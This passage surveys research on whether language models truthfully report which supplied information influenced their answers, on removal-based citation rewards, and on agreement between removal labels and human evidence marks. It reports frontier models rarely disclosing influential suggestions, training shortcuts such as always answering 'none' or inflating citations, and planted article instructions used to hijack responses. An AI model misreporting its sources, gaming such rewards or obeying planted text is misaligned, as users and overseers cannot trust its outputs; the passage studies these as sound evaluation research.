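Borderline cases were rare in their data, with 1% to 6% of suggestions unscored. A suggestion with a return rate of 0.5 gets a label five times for every three times it goes unscored, so if all the unscored suggestions had that rate, chance would have decided the labels of another 2% to 10% of suggestions. Leaving out the unscored suggestions makes models look slightly better. If 6% were unscored and a model did no better than chance on them, including them would lower a score of 0.86 to about 0.84.

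Zhou and colleagues estimated the noise in the labels by simulating four new answers for each suggestion. Between 97% and 98% of the labels stayed the same. Part of this stability comes from the labeling rule, because a suggestion that the model did not follow is never labeled influential, whatever the new answers are. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, about 95% of labels stayed the same. Even a predictor that reproduced every original label would score only 0.95 to 0.97 against the simulated labels.

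They also tried a stricter rule that labels agreeing answers only when all or none of the new answers match. A source with a return rate of 0.5 then gets a label only one time in eight. Their trained models' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.04, and the gains from training did not shrink, so label noise does not explain those gains.

### What eleven frontier models report

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions, each once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The questions came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged whether that line credited the suggestion and whether two answers matched.

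Balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for a model that always credits the suggestion or never does, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
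| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. They seldom disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response either. Influential suggestions were rare (126 to 396 per model), and most came from TruthfulQA, so the scores are less informative about ordinary factual questions.

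Some of the errors may come from how a model interprets "depends on", which could mean that the answer would have been different without the information, as the labels measure, or that the information supports the answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, four open models were told to use a document if it was relevant. When the document said that Paris is the capital of France, they typically reported it as their source, and with an irrelevant document they gave the same answer and reported their own knowledge. Under the removal rule, the first report is a false attribution, though many users would accept it.

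A clearer request helped only a little, at least with open models. Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to name only information whose removal would have changed its answer. On their main test set of 105 questions, the model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.56, but it still named only about one in five of the suggestions that had influenced its answers.

### Training a model on its own labels

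Zhou and colleagues then trained models to report influence with a method called CREDIT. It has four steps:

1. The model answers training questions with a suggestion or other information present and ends each answer with a line about what it relied on.
2. The researchers sample four answers without the information and apply the labelling rule.
3. They replace only the final line. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it reads "none".
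4. They train the model on the corrected responses, keeping its reasoning and answers unchanged.

The table compares CREDIT with several controls on the main test set.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Influential suggestions it left out | Other suggestions it wrongly credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Prompted to name only what would change the answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
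| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained on shuffled final lines | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The version trained on shuffled lines learned the same format but stayed at chance, so the gain comes from the labels. The version trained to admit influence in its reasoning did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but almost none of these admissions appeared in the final line that the user reads. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Models that had learned to predict whether an inserted word changed their decision still failed to mention that word in their explanations.

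CREDIT hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's answers. Two more training runs scored 0.87 and 0.90. The score was lower, 0.79, on the 1,708 questions given to the eleven frontier models, but still higher than any of theirs. Labels from one new answer instead of four gave 0.83 on the main test set, within the margin of error of 0.86, so four samples may be more than a tester needs for training.

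### Crediting every suggestion that the answer matches

A much simpler rule does nearly as well overall: credit the suggestion whenever the model's answer agrees with it. This needs no training or new answers. It never misses an influential suggestion, because a suggestion is labelled influential only if the model followed it. Its only mistake is to credit suggestions that the model did not need. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and on the largest set of questions it beat CREDIT on two of the four trained models.

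On 500 new questions with Qwen3-8B, the simple rule scored 0.98 when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 0.92 for CREDIT. A model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless somebody suggests it, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion is almost proof of influence. When the suggestion was correct, the simple rule scored 0.55 and CREDIT scored 0.79, because the model often knew the answer already.

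The fairest comparison uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the simple rule scores 0.50 by construction. On the same 500 questions, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.51 to 0.80. The 0.80 is better evidence than the headline 0.86, because a user can already see whether an answer agrees with their suggestion.

Some of the remaining skill may come from recognising hard questions, where a model is more likely to need help. Asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer scored 0.66 on these cases, even with the best cutoff. In another test, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the trained model's final line raised this to 0.87. The line therefore adds information, but much of its content can be predicted from the question and suggested answer alone. Zhou and colleagues do not claim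 that the model is introspecting.

### Rewarding citations by removal

A model's citations are also reports about its sources, and ordinary training does little for them. According to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, rewarding search agents for correct answers left the faithfulness of their citations statistically unchanged, in a test that would almost certainly have detected a shift of seven percentage points. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citations directly, using probabilities instead of changed answers. If the model cites a set of sentences E for a statement S, the reward has two parts:

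- Necessity is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the researchers remove E from the context.
- Sufficiency is the change in its log-probability when they keep only E and remove everything else.

The log-probability with the full context cancels when the two are added:

reward = log p(S | only E) − log p(S | context without E)

Because the reward tests a whole set of sentences, it can detect repeated evidence that removing one sentence at a time misses. In the earlier example of two newspaper reports, the statement has a probability of 0.90 with either report and 0.05 with neither. Citing neither gives a reward of ln(0.05 / 0.90) = −2.89, citing one gives ln(0.90 / 0.90) = 0, and citing both gives 2.89. The sentences about the architect, which are useful only together, give the same three rewards. The reward therefore trains the model to cite every copy of a fact as strongly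 as every necessary part of the evidence.

Chuang and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. They had it write ten candidate citations per statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. On LongBench-Cite, a set of long-document tests, the average citation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both. ContextCite with 256 runs, applied to the standard Llama-3.1-8B, scored 68.9.

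GPT-4o graded the citations by whether the cited sentences supported each statement, whereas the reward measured whether those sentences caused the statement. The improvement therefore goes beyond a better score on the reward. The results show that training a model with removal can improve the evidence it cites, but they don't show whether the citations became more faithful.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, apply a similar reward to the answer instead of the citation. They remove the documents that annotators marked as supporting evidence, one at a time, and take the largest fall in the answer's log-probability. The reward is zero if this fall is below a threshold, and otherwise it is the fall divided by the square root of the number of tokens. They multiply this reward by a correctness score, so that a model gets no reward for faithfully repeating a false document. Models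 trained with the removal reward scored more than three points higher than comparable models on a test that separates the use of documents from the use of memory.

This changes what the labels measure. The model gets a higher reward when its answer depends more on one document, so training can increase the leave-one-out effects themselves. Part of the increase could come from copying a document's wording, because the exact words become less probable when that document is removed, even if the fact is well known. The length correction is only partial. If every token has the same effect, an answer four times as long still gets twice the reward.

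### When the same labels train and grade the model

Rewarding a model by removal creates shortcuts that an independent grade can expose, but that a tester looking only at the reward could miss. In SelfCite, the citations with the highest reward were slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues trained on them directly, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, and its HotpotQA score fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Adding random nearby citations to the rejected examples until they were as long as the preferred ones raised the score to 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lowered it again to 64.4, and the average citation grew to 195 tokens.

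A model can also raise its score by changing its answers to fit its reports. Cheah and colleagues reward an explanation for mentioning an inserted word or hint if and only if the insertion changed the model's decision. Training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.66. But they computed the labels once, from the model before training, and acknowledge that its decisions may have drifted towards those labels. Their models also learned to write shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of mentioning something that did not matter.

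Zhou and colleagues saw signs of such a shortcut when they tried a variant of this reward with new labels for each answer. About 79% of the answers did not depend on the suggestion, so a model could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". It could also learn to ignore suggestions, which made "none" correct. The model's answers became more accurate during training, but its reports stayed at chance. Zhou and colleagues left out parts of the original setup, including the balance between cases where the suggestion influenced the answer and cases where it did not, so their result is not a fair test of Cheah and colleagues' method.

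CREDIT is less exposed to this problem because it keeps the model's answers during training. For the evaluation, Zhou and colleagues used unseen questions and computed new labels from the trained model's behaviour. The share of influential suggestions stayed at 21% for Qwen3-8B. The score therefore shows that the model learned to predict the result of removing a suggestion, but not whether removal was the right test, because training and grading use the same definition of influence. Both count a suggestion as not influential if it made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

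The model's ability to report what its answers depend on also generalized only partly. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on four types of information fixed this and helped with some types absent from its training, but with notes in the system prompt the score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

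Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. CREDIT left out 46% of influential sources when one of the four new answers matched the original, compared with 29% when none did. Annotators who examined 100 errors questioned eight labels, mostly because the judge had treated answers such as "rain" and "raindrops" as different. But in 48 of the 50 false attributions they examined, the model would have given the same answer without the source, even though its final line indicated that the answer would change.

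Anyone who can run the model again has a more reliable check than the model's own report. A single new answer without the suggestion matched the four-sample labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four samples. The check requires at least one extra answer per source, and Zhou and colleagues used eight extra answers for two sources.

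## How far the labels agree with human marks and planted evidence

Relevance labels come from running the model, while annotators mark evidence by reading the text. Comparing the two shows how often the source that most influenced the model is also one a careful reader would pick. A tester can also plant a sentence that changes the model's answer, so that they know the cause before measuring.

### Comparing the top-ranked source with human marks

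In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues used 3,279 questions about reading passages, scientific claims, contracts, Wikipedia articles, financial reports, clinical trials and government guidance. A typical document has 36 sources, mostly sentences and table rows, and annotators marked 2.4 of them on average. A random ordering of the sources puts a marked one first for 9.9% of the questions.

The models in this comparison choose from a fixed list of answers. Some are language models with extra training as classifiers, and others are ordinary language models prompted to pick an option. Choosing from a list avoids two problems with free text, where a source can influence the wording of an answer and the model can copy from an earlier sentence.

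The table shows how often each method's top-ranked source was one that annotators had marked. Jeff-1.1-Large is Gemma-4-31B-it with classifier training, and Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B is Qwen3.6-27B with the same kind of training. Jevidence is the method Cheng and colleagues propose.

| Model | Leave-one-out | ContextCite, 128 runs | Jevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 63% | 79% | 89% |
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 78% | 86% | 90% |
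| Qwen3.6-27B | 73% | 81% | 78% |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 80% | 87% | 85% |

On the eight models that Cheng and colleagues studied most closely, leave-one-out ranked a human-marked source first for 63% to 80% of the questions. The most influential source is therefore usually one that a person would also choose. All eight models were tested with the same documents and marks, so the variation comes from the models.

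Agreement is much weaker further down the ranking. Leave-one-out separated marked sources from the rest with an AUROC between about 0.72 and 0.79. BM25, a standard search formula that scores a source by the words it shares with the question, reached 0.78 without running the model. However, it put a marked source first for only 39% of the questions. If one marked source is enough for the answer, removing any of the others can have almost no effect, and their rank among the irrelevant sources is then mostly noise.

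ContextCite agreed with the annotators more often than leave-one-out did on all eight models. It also works by removing sources, but it removes about half of them at a time, so it can detect a passage that matters only when its copies are missing. The difference was especially large for clinical trials with Gemma-4-31B-it, at 81% for ContextCite and 39% for leave-one-out. This is probably because a trial report usually states its main result in several places. Some of the disagreement with human marks therefore comes from removing sources one at a time rather than from removal itself.

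These comparisons use rankings, but a source can rank first and still score too low to be labeled relevant. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B states which party an Australian politician represented. ContextCite correctly gives its highest score to the sentence in his biography that names the party, but that score is only 0.039, which on the log-odds scale is a change of about 4% in the odds. By comparison, the top source for one sentence of a news summary scored 34.3. An annotator would probably mark the sentence about the party as relevant, but a cutoff that requires the odds to change by a factor of two would exclude it.

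### Where leave-one-out misses the marked evidence

Jevidence scores a source by the attention the model pays to it, using a formula with two weights for each attention head. Cheng and colleagues chose the weights, without using human marks, so that the scores would correlate with leave-one-out effects on 44,747 other questions. Jevidence still put a marked source first more often than leave-one-out did on 20 of 24 models. The four exceptions were all Qwen3 models without classifier training.

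To find out how a method could agree with people better than its own training data did, they removed all the marked sources at once, and then tried keeping only those. They counted a fall of at least 0.05 in the probability of the model's answer as a change, and put each question in the first of these groups that it fitted:

1. Removing one marked source lowers the probability by at least 0.05.
2. No marked source does this alone, but removing all of them together does.
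3. Removing all the marked sources changes the probability by less than 0.05, although they would be enough to keep the answer if everything else were gone. Removing the whole document changes the answer, so unmarked sources must carry the evidence too.
4. The question fits none of these descriptions, usually because the model doesn't need the document.

In the first group, Jevidence led leave-one-out by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 points on Gemma-4-31B-it. In the other three groups, its lead was 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 points on Gemma-4-31B-it.

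These leads also give a rough size for the first group. Over all questions, Jevidence led by 11.9 points on Jeff-1.1-Large. For the groups' leads to average 11.9 points, the first group must contain between 43% and 63% of the questions. The same calculation for Gemma-4-31B-it, where the overall lead was 26 points, gives 27% to 43%. So for that model, most questions have no marked source whose removal lowers the probability of the answer by at least 0.05.

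A factor-of-two cutoff would find even fewer relevant sources. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 passes the test used here, but it is a factor of only 1.06. About half the questions have just two options, and on these an answer that loses half its probability is no longer the model's choice. A source would therefore count as relevant to these questions only if removing it changed the model's answer.

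Part of the pattern follows from how Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions. The first group contains every question for which leave-one-out gives a marked source a large score, so leave-one-out is bound to do well there and badly elsewhere. The sorting shows where the disagreements are, but it would exaggerate the contrast between the groups even if the effects were partly random.

The fourth group also mixes different cases, so its size would be a poor estimate of how many answers the model already knew. A model that has to choose between two options without the document may pick its original answer by luck, and the group can include questions that the model answered from unmarked sources alone.

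### Why the gap is not simply an error

Cheng and colleagues also ran a test that kept the supporting evidence the same but changed how much the model needed it. For 550 questions about financial reports, they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct. The proposed answer was the right number, a wrong number from a similar calculation, or the letter x. The human marks were identical in all three versions because the same rows of the report settle the question.

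Jevidence found the marked rows about equally often in each version. Leave-one-out found them much less often when the proposal was wrong or was the letter x, with a fall of 60% or more in some cases. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a lack of robustness. That is fair if the aim is to find evidence for a reader, but a correct measure of influence should give small effects for the letter x. A model can reject "x" as a percentage without the report, so removing the right row doesn't change the probability of "no".

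Removing the row can also leave the answer unchanged when the number being checked is wrong. If the model answers "no" whenever it can't confirm a number, it will reject a wrong number with or without the row, but it will accept the right number only with the row. Yet the row is equally good evidence for both answers.

Jevidence does not account for this difference because its formula uses only attention. In the training questions, sources that receive a certain pattern of attention tend to have large effects. A repeated or already known fact probably receives similar attention, so Jevidence gives it a high score even though removing it changes little.

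Other results confirm that much of the agreement with people comes from attention. Averaged over eight models, a formula trained on leave-one-out effects put a marked source first for 63% of the questions when it used attention only from the last position of the prompt. This rose to 84%, with the same training labels, when the formula used attention from the positions just before the last one. On the four Gemma-based models, adding up the attention from the last four positions, with no training, put a marked source first for 76% to 87% of the questions and beat leave-one-out on three of the models. The same sum reached only 13% to 45% on the Qwen-based models.

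Choosing the settings that best predict the effects of removing a source can reduce agreement with people. Cheng and colleagues set the number of earlier positions to include by testing which number best matched leave-one-out effects on held-out questions. For Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, the best match was eight positions, and with that setting Jevidence put a marked source first for 69% of the questions about financial reports. With seven positions, the figure would have been about 94%.

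Removal effects still contain much information about support. Locate, a tool from the search company Perplexity, learned to find evidence from examples with the correct passages marked, while Jevidence learned from leave-one-out effects. On the larger of the two Perplexity models that Cheng and colleagues tested, Locate put a human-marked source first for 90.9% of the questions and Jevidence did so for 91.3%. Leave-one-out effects from thousands of questions can thus replace human marks in training, even though the effect of removing one source may be a poor sign of whether it supports the answer.

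AttriBoT, from Liu and colleagues, tries only to reproduce the effects of removing sources, so human marks are the wrong standard for judging it or similar methods. If such a method found more human-marked evidence than exact leave-one-out does, its approximation would be inaccurate on those questions, however useful readers might find it.

### Marking the cause of an agent's action

Human marks are harder to interpret when an AI agent takes an action, because often no passage states what the agent should do. For *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built eight records of agents at work, all generated by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The likely cause of each action was in the agent's memory or a tool's output.

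In one record, a family's financial assistant starts with a strong preference for saving money. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive laptop and reports that the purchase has led to savings and extra income. Later the assistant recommends a $1,000 chair. A person reading the record would probably point to the report about the laptop, and the method also gave that step the highest score.

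To score the steps, Qian and colleagues show the model the record one step at a time and measure how much each new step raises the log-probability of the final action. If two steps contain the same decisive fact, this method gives the first all the credit, whereas removing steps one at a time (leave-one-out) would give both almost none.

The method then removes sentences from each of the highest-scoring steps, using only the record up to that step. In the full record, the assistant's later reasoning might keep the recommendation probable even after removing the laptop report. Cutting off the record prevents this, but the measured effect then applies to a shorter history than the one the agent acted on. Each sentence's score also includes how well that sentence alone supports the action, so it is not a pure leave-one-out effect.

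Eight records are enough to illustrate the method but not to estimate how often it agrees with people. If a method found the expected cause in six of eight records, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from 35% to 97%. Sentences from the same record are not independent, so counting them as separate cases would make the result look more certain than it is.

The researchers also designed the records with particular causes in mind, so the expected answer is a hypothesis about what caused the model's recommendation. One could test it directly by deleting the laptop report, letting the agent continue from there and seeing whether it still recommends the chair.

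### Planted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could detect planted attacks. They inserted instructions into articles to change a model's response, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source.

| Model | How the researchers obtained the text | Cases | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
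| Phi-3-mini | Automated search | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Automated search | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The paper's main text gives a success rate of more than 95% for handwritten and automated attacks, but only the result for Llama-3-8B is that high. The rate across all 133 cases is about 95% because 91 of them come from Llama-3-8B. The two Phi-3-mini results are based on so few cases that one more success or failure would change either by about five points.

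For the automated attacks, the researchers tried to keep only cases in which the planted text had worked. They kept 91 of 100 attempts on Llama-3-8B and about 2% of 1,000 on Phi-3-mini. Some selection like this is necessary, because a faithful method should give a low score to planted text that did not affect the model's output. But the results then apply only to successful attacks, and for Phi-3-mini to a very unusual group of them.

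In one failure, the planted instruction changed only a detail of an answer that otherwise followed the article, and ContextCite still ranked the instruction among the top three sources. In another, the attack only partly worked, and the model wrote something other than the intended response.

In a third case, the answer key was probably wrong. The planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article, and the model did refuse, but ContextCite traced the refusal to an ordinary sentence in the article about a disturbing event. The model also refused without the planted text. Counting this as an error penalises the method for finding what was probably the real cause. Running the model without the planted text in every case would catch such mistakes.

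### Why a strong planted cause is an easy test

A successful planted instruction often makes the model write something it would almost never write otherwise. If a response has a probability of 0.9 with the instruction and one in a million without it, the effect of removing the instruction is ln(900,000), or 13.7 nats, compared with 2.08 nats for removing the sentence that gives the opening year in the bridge example.

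Even a very inaccurate method can find an effect of 13.7 nats. Suppose only one of the 100 sources in a context matters, and a method's scores equal the true effects plus random errors with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The largest error among the other 99 sources would typically be about 5 nats. The method would rank the planted instruction first almost every time, but it would rank a source with an effect of 2.08 nats first only about 9% of the time.

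Planted instructions also avoid the main difficulties of real evidence. The instruction appears once, so no copy can replace it, and the model has no reason to produce the same response from memory. It usually has little to do with the rest of the article, so it doesn't depend on another source. If an attacker repeated the instruction, leave-one-out could fail, as it does when two newspaper articles report the same fact.

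A harder test would vary the strength of the planted text. The tester could include sentences that change the probability of a response by factors of 1.5, 2, 4 and 100, and report how often a method finds each kind. They could also plant the same fact twice, or split it between two sentences. Before grading any method, they should measure the effect of removing all the planted text together, because it may differ from the effect they intended.

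### Interpreting a disagreement

When a removal label conflicts with a human mark or a planted cause, another run of the model can often show why.

| Finding | Possible reasons | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A person marked the source, but removing it has little effect | Another source repeats the fact, the model knows it, or the answer does not need it | Remove all the marked sources together, then the whole context |
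| Nobody marked the source, but removing it has a large effect | The model misread it, it connects two other sources, the annotator missed it, or the change in the text disturbed the model | Read the source, then remove an unrelated sentence of similar length |
| The tester planted the source, but removing it has little effect | The planted text did not cause the response, or the context contains another copy | Run the model without any of the planted text |

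The label can still be right when the model misread a source or already knew the fact. But if the change to the text itself disturbed the model, the model may not have used the information in the source.

Agreement with human marks is also ambiguous. A source with a large effect and a human mark very likely contains evidence that the answer depended on, but a method could find many such sources just by looking for text that supports the answer. Agreement with a planted cause is better evidence that a method detects influence, provided the tester has confirmed that the response disappears without the cause. However, agreement on an instruction with an effect of 13.7 nats is almost no evidence that labels are right for sources with effects near 0.69 nats, the threshold under the factor-of-two rule.
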